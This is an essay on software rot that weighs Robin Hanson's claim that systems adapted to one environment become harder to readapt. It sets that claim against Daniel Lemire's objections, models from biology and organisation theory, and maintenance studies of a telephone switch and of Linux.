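# Software Rot and the Limited Adaptability of Systems Trained to One Environment

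## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Software rot is the gradual loss of a computer program's usefulness without physical damage. A program can stop working even though its stored code hasn't changed. It can also keep working while each new change takes more work than the last. Programmers use the term for both problems, but the economist Robin Hanson has built a general theory of ageing systems on only one of them.

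Dormant rot happens to software that is left unchanged while its surroundings change. The usual example is the two-digit year field, which stores 1965 as 65 and fails when the century turns. The Jargon File, a lexicon of programmers' slang, gives an earlier case under *software rot*. In 1990 a man born in 1889 tried to renew his driver's licence in Raleigh, North Carolina, and the computer system refused to issue the card, probably because ages of 101 and 1 look the same in two digits. The program failed because one of its assumptions did not fit his case, not because anything in it had worn out.

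Active rot happens to software that people keep modifying. In an online shop's first year, for example, its programmers might be able to correct the sales tax by editing one file. After ten years of additions, every such fix requires editing five files, for the checkout, the invoice, the refund form, the monthly accounts and the export to the warehouse. Customers see no difference, but an hour's work now takes the programmers three days, and some of their fixes break something else.

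Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University and previously spent nine years as a software engineer, makes a claim about active rot. He thinks the shop's program, an old dog and a specialised beetle have the same problem.

### Hanson's hypothesis

His plainest statement of it dates from about the middle of 2016, in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, his blog. "Systems that adapt to contexts", he wrote, "tend to get more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts." To readapt a system is to take one that already fits one environment and adjust it so that it works in another. Hanson had held the view for some time. In a 2012 post he had listed human brains, animal brains, software, product design, species and individual cells as cases of it. He also used it in his book *The Age of Em*, about a future economy of emulations, or ems: hypothetical computer copies of particular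 human brains that behave as the originals would. (He guessed that an em would grow fragile within a few subjective centuries.)

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he recast the idea as one about complex adaptive systems, which are systems of many interacting parts whose relations change as the system adjusts to its surroundings. He added to the list firms, empires, production plans, legal systems and machine learning systems, which he thinks usually have more trouble learning a very different domain after training in one. He acknowledged that he had no data on cities, professions, languages or art genres.

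The claim has grown stronger as well as wider. The 2016 sentence describes a tendency, while the later post adds that we do not know how to prevent rot "at any remotely reasonable cost". Hanson allows exceptions for small and simple systems, stable environments, "crazy amounts of redesign effort", and some generalist species. He grants in Overcoming Bias' *What Makes Stuff Rot?* that refactoring, the standard remedy of rewriting a program's internal structure without changing what the program does, delays the decay, but only for a while and at substantial cost. In August 2025 he still told the host of the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) that systems rot "and in the end we usually just throw them away".

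In *Rot*, a recorded conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard for Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson says that rotten software is harder to *usefully* change. Anyone can still open the file and type, but it is harder to find an edit that leaves everything else working. He ties this difficulty to modularity, the division of a system into parts that people can change with few matching changes in other parts. For example, a car maker can redesign the windscreen without touching the brakes. The parts of the online shop are no longer independent in this way.

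This draws on a distinction Hanson has used for years, between architecture and content. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else, with a spectrum between the two. In the shop, the list of products is content, because a clerk can add a teapot in a minute. The assumption that every price is in dollars is architecture, because the checkout, the refunds and the accounts all rely on it. Biologists and design theorists call it entrenchment when a feature becomes hard to change because many others depend on it. Hanson adds on Overcoming Bias that an architecture becomes harder to change as it gets bigger and as people fit more content to it.

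### Lemire's objection

The fullest reply came from the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, published on 3 July 2015, he restated the idea as a law that any software system is bound to decline and that engineers can modify a program only a few times before it crumbles. This is stronger than Hanson's "tend to" and much easier to refute.

Lemire's counterexamples are old programs that many people have altered heavily. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, to run Unix on PCs with a 386 processor. After years of revision, it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. The name of the Apache web server is a pun on "patched". The library of functions Lemire uses in Java dates from 1998 or earlier and has, he says, become more flexible through repeated updates. Oracle's database is a harder case for him.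 Some companies were replacing it with newer products because its engineers had not built it to run on thousands of servers in a cloud. Lemire answers that Oracle had not got worse and was far more flexible than ever.

Lemire credits modularity above all. When a phone loses its sound, the fault probably lies in the sound driver, which is a few thousand lines long, so a programmer can ignore the millions of other lines. He also credits test suites, version control and abstraction, a more refined form of modularity in which high-level code relies on low-level code without dealing with its details. Abstraction lets a programmer write a music player without knowing which sound chip the phone has. Programmers do complain of "technical debt", the result of quick changes made without solid tests, documentation or design, but Lemire regards that as bad practice, as likely in young software as in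 old. His only real concession is that layers of abstraction leak. An error at any level can produce strange results far above it, which may limit how many layers programmers can stack.

Lemire argues that if the conjecture holds, someone should be able to measure a program's "software age", the damage that programmers do as they work on it. Linux, which thousands of people modify, should then age faster than a program that people seldom modify, but he believes the reverse. His demand for a measure is fair, but the comparison is a poor test because, as he notes, the best projects attract the most updates. If programmers choose to work on code that is easy to change, heavily modified software will look flexible even if each modification does a little harm. A fairer test would follow the same program over time.

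Lemire softened his position somewhat that December. In *The courage to face what we do not understand*, Lemire (2015) described a "cognitive rigidity" that grows with knowledge and saw no reason why an artificial intelligence would be exempt. He argued that a machine trained for years on one task reaches a point where any small change makes it worse, so it stops learning. A different program that starts from new assumptions can then overtake it. He thought this was avoidable, and cited Intel as a firm that, as of 2015, had kept adopting new techniques.

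### Whether Hanson's answer can fail

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Lemire's examples had grown old and large because they never changed their core architecture. People keep building on an architecture that suits a stable problem well enough, since starting a competitor from scratch is too much trouble. But when a new environment needs a different architecture, a new system mostly has to replace the large one. Hanson thought this was probably why companies were leaving Oracle.

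This could explain away any counterexample, because one can always infer that the problem was stable if a system lasts and that it changed if people abandon the system. Linux went from desktop PCs to telephones and server farms, which looks like a change of environment by any ordinary standard, but Hanson can always say that one architecture happened to suit them all. His definition makes the claim even harder to test. If architecture means the part that people cannot easily change, then it is hard to change by definition, and no observation can support or refute that claim.

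The rule of growth, by contrast, could turn out to be false. Version histories show which files programmers have had to change together. A researcher could use them to identify the core of a program in its fifth year, without knowing what happened to it later, and then track how much work it took to change that core in the tenth and fifteenth years. The researcher would also need a separate measure of how much the environment had changed, such as the number of new kinds of hardware. If the maintainers of a large program repeatedly replaced central parts, and the work required stayed flat or fell, that would count against Hanson.

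Hanson's answer to Lemire preserves the claim but narrows it to permit unlimited additions within a well-matched architecture. This fits poorly with what he told Callard in Minds Almost Meeting, that routine changes for new hardware and new customer demands steadily erode modularity. By that account, decades of patches should have made Linux harder to modify, but his answer to Lemire does not require this.

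A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias pointed out that an architecture may lose flexibility because people bend it to support particular content, or it may never have been flexible enough to cope when the world changed. The two histories look alike from outside. The reader's example of the second was the programming language C, in which generic code (code that works for many types of data) is ugly because the designers didn't build the language for that purpose, rather than because hasty patches spoiled it. On this reading, Oracle's trouble with the cloud is the same sort of problem.

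### Four claims under one name

"Rot" in fact covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

1. The system readapts more slowly than it once did. To show this, someone has to attempt the same kind of change, with the same budget, on an early and a late version of one system.
2. The system readapts more slowly than a fresh system. This takes a race between old and new towards the same target.
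3. Replacing the system is cheaper than readapting it. Here the whole bill counts, including the cost of rebuilding everything that the old system already does.
4. No affordable design avoids the problem. No number of failures could prove this, while one cheap design that people readapted many times, in a changing environment, would refute it.

Some invented figures for the shop show that some of the claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that adding a second currency would have taken two weeks in the shop's first year and would take ten now, while a new program could reach the same point in four. The old program is then slower to adapt than it used to be and slower than a new one. But if rebuilding the refunds, the accounts and the warehouse link would take another hundred weeks, the owners should keep what they have. Suppose instead that the second currency would have taken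 ten weeks even in the first year, because the original design assumed dollars throughout. The change would still take six weeks longer in the old program than in a new one, but this would not be rot, because the old program was never quicker to change in this way.

It isn't obvious which way the effect should run. Karl Hallowell, commenting on a post about ems at Overcoming Bias, argued that a system that changed recently is probably easier to change again than one that has long stayed the same, because it may have picked up ways of changing. He also thought that designers who expect a redesign can prepare for it, for instance by keeping a plain base version to return to, like a stock car that they can build into either a truck or a racing car. If he is right, a history of readaptation could suggest that a system will be easier to adapt again.

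Rewrites are limited evidence that software rots, because people may have other reasons for them. Lemire attributes many rewrites to taste: writing code is more fun than reading it, and young programmers in particular like to start afresh. Hanson thinks taste is far too small a cause to explain something so common. He told Callard that Google rewrites basically all of its software every three years, though he gave no source for the figure. Even an accurate count of rewrites would not show how much money and effort it would have taken to keep the old software. Deaths are also limited evidence, since a system that does not decay can still die, as Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias. A chance of death that rises with age suggests decay.

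Anyone citing evidence about rot also has to specify which system they mean, whether a component or the larger system it belongs to. Otherwise, the two sides can both be right about the same event. When Linux maintainers swap an old driver for a better one, for example, they replace the driver and readapt the kernel at the same time. Hanson makes the related point in Overcoming Bias that whole competitive fields often improve while each competitor in them rises and falls.

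Artificial neural networks make some of these comparisons much easier because researchers can save a checkpoint, a copy of a model at one point in its training from which training can restart, and then give the young and old versions of the same network the same new task. Such trials can reveal two faults that are easy to confuse. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures of birds, then cars, then ships. If it can no longer sort the birds, that is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a network learns new ones. If it learns to sort the ships less well than it would have at the outset with the same amount of training, that is loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn new material. A network can have either fault without the other. Hanson's claim is about loss of plasticity, so catastrophic forgetting is not evidence for it.

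Developers first put language models, the systems behind chatbots, through pretraining, a long course of training on broad data. They then fine-tune them, which is a shorter course of training that fits the model to a particular use. In catastrophic overtraining, longer pretraining improves the pretrained model but leaves it worse after later modification. That would be close to Hanson's pattern, in which a system performs better now but readapts less well later.

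Commenters on Overcoming Bias had already disagreed about whether networks should rot at all. One argued that hand-written programs rot because almost every intermediate version between two working ones is broken, whereas a network can move to a new task in small steps, each of which still works, and still benefit from what it learned before. The reply was that networks have less architecture than ordinary programs but still have some, so the same problem should appear. Both sides argued from principle, and trials are needed to settle the question.

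### Three other explanations

A system may look rotten for reasons that have nothing to do with its history of adaptation.

A system may become less adaptable because its parts are damaged. This is the obvious explanation for old age in people. Lemire describes how the brain loses neurons and connections, hormones run short, and inflammation sets in, and he says a person who reaches ninety has about a one in three chance of dementia. A commenter on Overcoming Bias adds that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, though their tasks never change, and asks why the brain should need a separate explanation. Hanson looks for one because software can become harder to modify even when its bits stay perfect for a century. In Minds Almost Meeting, he infers that an ageing brain probably becomes rigid in the same way, because learning adds interconnections. Software shows that a system can grow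 rigid without damage to its parts, but not that brains do. Bodily damage and accumulated learning both increase with age, so it is hard to separate their effects by studying ageing people.

The environment may have changed. This is dormant rot, which can also affect programs that people are modifying, so it is easy to mistake for active rot. The computer scientist John Regehr describes several ways it can happen. A new compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) can make a program run faster and expose a timing fault that was already there, or attackers can learn a new technique that reveals many vulnerabilities in code that had seemed secure. Reusing software in a new setting can also cause it. His example is flight 501 of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 with guidance software that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. Restoring the old compiler and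 the old machine is, in principle, a simple check. If the trouble disappears, the program had not lost any of its capacity to change, and its maintainers had only fallen behind changes in its environment.

The owner may also be able to change but have good reason not to. In an example from Lemire, someone with five years' experience of Java has a large advantage over a beginner and a strong incentive to ignore newer languages. Scientists who cling to an old theory may be in the same position. One commenter on Overcoming Bias took the saying that outdated theories give way only when their users die as a sign of lost flexibility. Another replied that a sixty-year-old physicist has decades of knowledge that is useful only under the old theory, and that this incentive, together with ordinary biological ageing, explains the pattern without rot. A test that separates reluctance from inability has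 to give the learner enough reason to change, fix the time allowed, and measure how well the learner does.

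## Why adapting to one environment could make the next adaptation harder

If a system's history makes it harder to change, past adaptations must have left something in the system that makes the next one harder. In a program, this is most likely the links between its parts. Biologists, management theorists and statisticians have described other ways a system can become hard to change. Some of these explain why complicated systems are hard to change, but not why an old system should be harder to change than a new one.

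### Changes that must stay matched

Hanson's account starts with a new requirement that can't be met by changing only one part of a program. Suppose the online shop begins to sell abroad. The checkout has to calculate foreign tax, the invoice has to show it and the refund form has to return it, so the programmers change all three files to match. The next year, a government changes how shops round the tax. Whoever edits the checkout must also edit the invoice and the refund form, or the totals will differ. Hanson thinks the same happens with written rules. In Minds Almost Meeting, he gives the example of an organisation whose rule on salaries may have to match its rule on travel expenses.

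Callard asked why programmers don't choose changes that avoid relying on a match. Hanson called this a deep question and said he had no good answer, but that people who write a lot of software see it happen. This leaves a gap in his argument. The shop's programmers could have put the tax calculation in one new file for the other three to use, which would have made the rounding change easy. Hanson accepts that a more general structure is the better solution, but says such structures are hard to find and people typically don't bother to look. On this account, links build up because a patch takes less work today than a search, so the explanation depends as much on programmers' incentives as on software.

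Some arithmetic shows how much the links could matter. Suppose that each part the programmers change forces them, on average, to change R other parts. One edit leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is 0.5, one edit touches 2 parts in the end. If R is 0.9, it touches 10. At R = 1 every change forces another on average, and the sum has no finite limit short of the size of the system. (The formula assumes that changes rarely lead back to a part that someone has already altered, which is reasonable in a large program until R gets close to 1.)

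On this account, the number of parts an edit touches stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. If R starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 a year, an edit touches 2 parts at first, 4 after five years, 10 after eight and 20 after nine. This can happen even if the patches in the ninth year are no sloppier than those in the first. Growth in size alone does not raise R. If the shop doubles its number of files but each edit still forces the same number of others, an edit touches as many parts as before.

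### Parts that others rest on

A part can also become hard to change because people build on it, even if nobody patches it badly. The philosopher William Wimsatt and the psychologist Jeffrey Schank have studied this in living things. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) represents a developing organism as a set of points joined by arrows, each running from a part or process to something it affects. A part's entrenchment is measured by counting everything that can be reached by following the arrows from it.

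In the simplest models, the chance that changing a part will be an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts downstream of it. Suppose each downstream part has a 90% chance of tolerating the change. The chance that all of them tolerate it is about 35% with ten downstream parts and about 0.5% with fifty.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea using a simulation by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. He had evolved populations of 100 small gene networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, and had made the loss of any good connection equally harmful. After 1,000 generations, random mutation had replaced about 45% of the good connections. Kauffman concluded that selection could not preserve a particular wiring in large networks. Wimsatt and Schank changed one assumption, so that losing a connection did more harm when more genes lay downstream of it. Their networks lost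 about as many connections as his, but almost all of the lost connections had few genes downstream. The direction of this result was not very surprising, since they had built in the extra harm, but they could not have assumed how little extra harm it would take.

This lets Hanson avoid the circularity in his definition of architecture, because a researcher can count how many other parts depend on a part without knowing whether anyone will later manage to change it. Entrenchment also explains how a system could grow for decades by addition while its core hardly changes, which is how Hanson answered Lemire's example of Linux. Wimsatt has since extended entrenchment to engineered technology in *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021).

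Biology also has exceptions, such as amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins, in which some early stages of development vary more between related species than later ones. The earliest stages would be expected to vary least, because everything in an adult animal depends on what happened in the embryo. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that their models are too simple because the models leave out modules, spare parts and duplicates. A duplicate gene can keep doing the old job while the other copy changes. Programmers similarly keep an old interface running beside a new one until nobody needs the old one.

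### Stuck on a nearby peak

Kauffman is also the source of the NK model, which shows what happens when parts affect one another's usefulness. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, sets it out. A system has N parts, and each part can be in one of two states. What a part contributes to the system's performance depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts, and the performance of the whole is the average of the N contributions:

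F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N.

Each contribution is a random number between 0 and 1. When one part switches state, the model draws a new number for every contribution that depends on that part, so a switch that raises one part's contribution can easily lower another's.

Biologists describe this as a landscape in which height represents performance. A system that can change only one part at a time, and keeps only changes that improve performance, climbs until no single change would help. It then stays there, even if a much higher peak is only a few changes away.

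If K is 0, there is only one peak, and a system of 20 parts that starts from a random design reaches it in about ten steps. If K is 19, so that every part depends on every other, about 50,000 of the million or so possible designs are local peaks (the formula is 2^N/(N + 1)), and the climb ends after about three steps. Altenberg adds that as these fully interdependent systems get larger, the expected height of the peak they reach falls towards the average height of all possible designs. Kauffman called this the "complexity catastrophe".

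In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), Daniel Levinthal applied the NK model to organisations. In his version, a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect because its starting point determines which peak it finds. Tightly coupled firms, whose features strongly affect one another's value, fail at high rates when the environment changes. Their survival is associated with successful reorientation, whereas loosely coupled firms can survive through local adjustments. Other modellers in economics and management eagerly adopted the NK model, although *Pseudo-NK*, which proposes a revised version, argues that the move from biology damaged the model.

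In the NK model, K is fixed from the start, so a system does not become more tangled as it adapts. This is an important gap in a theory of rot. If the environment changes so completely that every contribution takes a new random value, the old design is just another random starting point, and a new firm that also starts at random will do no better. Newcomers can still have an advantage in the model if their founders can pick a distant design that the old firm could not reach one step at a time. But the old firm cannot become less adaptable than it was when it was new unless adaptation raises K, as Hanson's matched changes would.

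### Many traits at once

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher described a different difficulty, which arises even when there is only one peak. He represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. One point in that space is the ideal combination of traits, and a mutation moves the organism a short step in a random direction. If there is only one trait, half of all short steps lead towards the ideal, but if there are many, most steps that improve one trait make others worse.

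For a system with n traits at distance d from the ideal, the chance that a step of length r is an improvement is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds r√n/(2d). If the step is a tenth of the distance, the chance of improvement is about 44% with 10 traits, 31% with 100 and 6% with 1,000.

The evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr found that complexity slows adaptation even more than this. He built on work by Motoo Kimura that connected Fisher's geometry with the population genetics of selection (*Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity*, 2021). A helpful mutation contributes to adaptation only if it spreads, and a slightly helpful one often dies out by chance. In a complex organism, helpful mutations are less likely to spread, and those that do spread bring smaller gains. *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* (Orr, 2000) concludes that the rate of adaptation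 therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits, so an organism with ten times as many traits adapts at most a tenth as fast.

This effect too comes from complexity rather than age, so a new species with the same number of traits would adapt just as slowly. Orr's result would lead to rot only in a system that gains traits as it adapts. Even then, the number of traits might overstate the system's complexity, because traits that vary together act as fewer dimensions. Orr suggested that one could define an effective number of dimensions for a species. Fisher had also assumed that every mutation affects every trait, but *The adaptive space of complexity*, a blog post about a later genomic study, reports that most genes affect few traits and that their effects fall into modules. The researchers thought that genes with several effects had promoted the evolution of complexity.

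### A learner with a long memory

A system can also become slow to change even if it has no tangled parts. For example, suppose a program estimates how often a coin lands heads. It starts with a count of one head and one tail (a Beta(1,1) prior), so after n tosses its estimate is (heads + 1)/(n + 2). The coin lands heads 90% of the time for n tosses, and then someone replaces it with one that lands heads 10% of the time.

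A learner that has seen n tosses needs about n more before its estimate falls below one half, because the new surplus of tails has to cancel the old surplus of heads. After 1,000 tosses, it therefore needs about 100 times as many new tosses as it would after 10.

Counting every toss equally is right as long as nobody swaps the coin, and after 1,000 tosses the estimate is typically off by only about 0.0095. But the learner now adapts more slowly than it used to, because it takes a lot of new evidence to outweigh what it already has. A fresh learner would easily beat it after a swap, so from outside the slowdown looks like rot.

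The learner could adapt faster by gradually forgetting old tosses. Suppose it multiplies the weight of every old toss by 0.98 each time it sees a new one. After the coin changes, its estimate then never needs more than about 35 tosses to cross one half, however long its history. But over a long run with the same coin, its estimate is less accurate, because it is never better than one based on about 100 tosses. Its typical error settles at about 0.030, which is three times the error after 1,000 tosses of a learner that weights all tosses equally. Which learner does better depends on how often the coin changes.

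A learner that allows for swaps can avoid most of this trade-off. Suppose its model includes only one other coin, the one that favours tails, and it starts with odds of a thousand to one against a swap. Each tail is nine times as likely from that coin, so four tails in a row shift the odds to more than six to one in favour of a swap. The learner can then disregard a thousand earlier tosses at once. Learning of a change would not remove software rot so easily. If a government tells the shop's programmers that the tax has changed, they believe it immediately but still have to edit five files.

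### Systems that get easier to change

Modularity weakens every mechanism here that works through interference between parts. If few links cross from one module to another, the effects of an edit don't spread far, and a mutation that improves one trait doesn't affect most of the others. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias therefore doubted that entrenchment limits large systems very much, since the whole can adapt even when many of its parts are too interconnected to be worth changing. Another commenter inferred that the more an entrenched system can adapt, the less reason anyone has to replace it.

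Hanson argues elsewhere on Overcoming Bias that when a complex system changes its design to adapt, the result is rarely a set of modules that someone could swap out. Simulations suggest that whether a system becomes modular depends on what it has had to adapt to. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that simulated circuits evolve a modular structure if their goals keep changing but still share the same sub-goals. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon examined how quickly such systems readapt.

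Their circuits had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and one output. One population evolved towards a fixed goal, which was to turn the output on if x differs from y or w differs from z. For the other, the goal changed every 20 generations to a similar one, for example one in which x and y had to match instead of differ. Over 100,000 generations, the circuits with the fixed goal became tangled, even though the problem divides neatly into parts. Those with changing goals evolved one module for each pair of inputs and another to combine the results.

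After a few thousand generations, the circuits evolved under varying goals could often adapt to a switch of goal within one generation. They needed only one or two mutations, although the switch reversed about half of the correct answers. The circuits evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. The experimenters saw a similar difference in a second model, in which RNA molecules evolved to fold into a given shape.

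Part of this is memory, because the varying population had met those goals before. So Parter and colleagues also set goals that neither population had seen. When they mixed the two populations in equal numbers and set a goal that combined familiar sub-goals in a new way, descendants of the varying population took over in about 75% of runs with circuits and 68% with RNA. When one sub-goal was new, the varying circuits still took over about 70% of the time, but the varying RNA had no clear advantage. When the new goal was random, without the familiar division into parts, the two populations were equally likely to take over. The circuits had become flexible only towards changes that resembled past ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* compares this to learning systems, which can also handle new cases by picking up the regularities in old ones.

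Flexibility also had a drawback, because the adaptable circuits usually had more gates than their current goal required. When Parter and colleagues took some of these circuits, held the goal constant and added a slight penalty for extra gates, the circuits lost their flexibility within a few tens of generations.

Of these models, I find this one the closest match to Hanson's pattern. Spare structure makes a circuit easy to change, but it is a burden while conditions stay the same, so selection removes it. Hanson's example of a beetle works the same way. A generalist that settles in a desert becomes better suited to the desert, and would then find a jungle harder to adapt to than its ancestors would have. Callard gave a mechanical example. She could remove the battery from her old Apple laptop by twisting a nickel in the back, but the later model was smaller and its battery was sealed in.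 However, the races in the simulation were between populations with different histories, so they don't show that a population starting from nothing would have beaten either of them.

Other models reach similar results in different ways. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect of varying goals in a model simple enough to solve with equations, so the effect is not just an artifact of the simulations. Altenberg grew systems one gene at a time, giving each new gene random connections and keeping it only if performance improved. As the systems grew and performance rose, selection increasingly favoured genes that affected few functions, which is the opposite of what Hanson expects. Modularity is also not the only way to stay adaptable. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene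 Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts evolved against parasites, and innovation came from networks that were sensitive to change. Modularity did not increase under any settings the researchers tried.

### When theory predicts rot

Theory predicts rot when each adaptation makes a system's parts more dependent on one another. This is most likely when new demands cut across the existing division into parts, as foreign tax did in the shop, and when whoever makes the change gains from a quick fix or a leaner design. Demands that keep recombining familiar sub-goals have the opposite effect. Karl Hallowell suggested that recent change makes further change easier, which is true of the circuits as long as the next change is of a familiar kind.

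A stable environment can keep software from rotting, but it can also make a system harder to adapt. Hanson told Callard that software libraries for handling matrices have not rotted, because mathematicians don't want to change what a matrix is. A programmer can come back to the code decades later and it still works. Nobody has had to patch it, so it has gathered no new links. But the circuits lost their flexibility because their goal stayed the same while selection favoured economy. The matrix library works well because nobody has needed it to do anything else, so its durability doesn't show that it would be easy to change.

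The remaining condition concerns repair. Programmers can remove dependencies as well as add them. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* tracks one such effort, a redesign intended to make Mozilla's web browser more modular. Hanson agrees that programmers can refactor a program more than once, but he told Callard in *Minds Almost Meeting* that refactoring is less effective the next time.

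Whether he is right makes a large difference. Suppose the shop's R is 0.8, so that an edit touches 5 parts, and each year's patches add 0.05. If a yearly refactoring always removes 0.05, an edit will still touch 5 parts after a hundred years. If the first refactoring removes 0.05 and each later one removes 10% less than the one before, an edit touches between 6 and 7 parts after five years and 39 after ten, and R passes 1 in the eleventh year.

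## Records of large software systems under long maintenance

Researchers can use maintenance records to study how quickly links build up in real programs and whether repairs keep pace. Companies that write large programs usually store every edit, with its date, its author and the files it touched. With ten or twenty years of these records, researchers can check whether later changes spread further or caused more faults than earlier ones.

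### Lehman's laws and Parnas's surgeons

Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman began this kind of research at IBM in the early 1970s. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) recounts their report that it was nearly impossible to add code to an aged system without introducing faults. Lehman later proposed "laws of software evolution", eventually eight in all. Two of them resemble active rot: a program's complexity increases unless someone works to reduce it, and its quality declines unless its owners keep adapting it carefully. Two others hold that a program in use must keep changing and must keep growing. The remaining four describe the maintenance process, and one of these holds that an organisation's rate of work stays roughly constant.

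The law of increasing complexity is hard to disprove, because if a program gets simpler, a defender of the law can say that somebody must have done the work to simplify it. *Evolution, Growth, and Cloning in Linux*, a set of slides from the University of Waterloo that condenses Lehman's ideas, gives a firmer prediction that growth should slow as a system gets bigger, because its complexity tends to limit its ability to grow.

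In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas distinguished the ageing of programs that nobody updates from the ageing that updates cause, the same division as dormant and active rot. His example of the first kind was a program he had written in 1960, which would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but which nobody would want to use.

Parnas called the second kind "ignorant surgery", in a passage that the open-source organisation Eclipse reproduces. Someone who doesn't know the idea behind a program makes a change that violates it. From then on, a programmer has to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. Each new change then takes longer and is more likely to introduce bugs.

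This adds to Hanson's account of matched changes, because some of the damage is the loss of programmers' knowledge of the code. Two companies could own identical copies of the online shop's program, and the one whose original programmers had stayed would find it easier to modify. Version histories record the code in detail but contain very little information about who still understood it.

### A telephone switch

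Eick and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure active rot. They had the complete change history of the software for a telephone switch, the machine that connects calls. The software was about fifteen years old and had roughly 100 million lines of source code in 5,000 modules, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The main results come from one of its roughly 50 subsystems, which had about 100 modules and 2,500 files. About 500 people had made 130,000 edits to that subsystem.

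"Does Code Decay?" defines code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. The paper notes that one might add "more difficult to change than it used to be". Hanson's claim needs this addition, since code that was badly designed from the start hasn't rotted.

Eick and colleagues' clearest measure was the span of a change, meaning the number of files it touches. They gave three reasons why a wide span makes a change harder: the developer has to learn about unfamiliar files from colleagues, the change is more likely to alter the connections between parts, and it is usually bigger. The chance that a change touched more than one file fell during the subsystem's early development, when programmers were still building many files at once. It was lowest in 1989, at less than 2%, and then rose to more than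 5% by 1996, a statistically significant increase.

The chance more than doubled in seven years, although about 19 changes in 20 still touched a single file in 1996. That share is only partly reassuring because the changes were small. Developers divided each job into separate requests, and a new feature such as call waiting typically took hundreds of jobs. A feature could therefore affect many parts of the system while most of its individual requests stayed within one file.

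There are also reasons to doubt that rot caused the whole rise. Eick and colleagues accept that some of it may reflect the subsystem's growth. At some point the organisation also changed how it assigned work. Each module used to have its own developer, but later the developer of a feature changed whatever code the feature required. A job that three people would have recorded as three narrow changes could then appear in the history as one wide change, even if the code was no more tangled.

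A second measure tracked which modules developers changed together. In 1988 there were two clear clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26, and a change in one cluster rarely involved the other. The researchers divided the distance between the clusters by a measure of how spread out each was. The resulting score fell from 6.43 in 1988 to 3.77 in 1989 and 3.56 in 1996. By the end, the clusters were no longer visible on the researchers' map.

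They took the rising span as a sign that modularity was breaking down, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. Nearly all of the fall in the score came in one year, before the span began to rise. Each map used all the changes up to its date, though, so it may have been slow to show later movements. A sudden merger looks more like the effect of one large new demand than of slow, steady wear.

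The record of faults also supports Hanson less than it first appears to. The best predictor of a module's future faults was the number of large, recent changes to it. Once the model included those changes, adding the module's size or complexity didn't improve the predictions. In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, Graves, Karr and colleagues likewise found that a module's change history generally predicted its faults better than measurements of the code itself did. Eick's team concluded that changes to code cause its decay.

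But in their model the effect of a change falls by about half each year. This looks more like programmers making mistakes and then finding them than like each change doing lasting damage, because then old changes would keep causing faults. A simpler version of the model also predicted that code would have about two thirds as many faults as otherwise similar code a year younger.

The most direct evidence would be the hours developers spent. The company recorded these only for whole features, and the researchers had usable data on 54. Features that touched more files took more effort, but the model explained only 38% of the variation and, oddly, predicted less effort for features that needed more separate edits. The researchers called these results suggestive. The analysis also does not show that a comparable feature took more hours in 1996 than in 1989. *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration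 Management Databases* (Graves and Mockus, 1998) presents a method for identifying what had made changes harder over time, which is closer to the measure Lemire asked for.

Eick and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell a design that was wrong for the job from one that later changes have violated. The switch provides an example. Its original designers assumed that each subscriber's telephone stays in one place, and mobile phones broke that assumption. Adding mobile phones would have been hard even when the code was new, but forcing them into the old design probably made later changes harder as well.

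"Does Code Decay?" concluded that code decay is real and probably general in large projects, but that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking". Developers could still add features to the telephone switch whose software it studied after fifteen years.

### Linux and the fate of the laws

Godfrey and Tu (2001) found in *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software* that the Linux kernel was still growing at a geometric rate, even though it already had more than two million lines of code. If complexity limits growth, the kernel's growth should have slowed by then. They found that several other open-source systems also appeared to break some of Lehman's laws. Growth as fast as the kernel's is exceptional even among open-source programs, but many of them grow by a fairly constant amount each year, which is not a slowdown either.

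This supports Lemire, but it doesn't settle his dispute with Hanson, because a program can grow without any change to its core. The Waterloo slides propose that Linux grows quickly partly through cloning, in which a programmer copies an existing driver and alters the copy to suit a new device. This was a hypothesis that the researchers were testing on the drivers for one family of storage devices. If it is right, thousands of new lines may show only that drivers are easy to add. Cloning may also create more work later, since a fault in the original driver is also present in every copy.

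Total growth also does not show how much labour produced it. If the number of contributors to a program triples while the code they add each year doubles, the program grows faster, but each contributor adds a third less on average. Lehman expected an organisation's rate of work to stay roughly constant, which is more plausible for a department at IBM than for a project that anyone can join.

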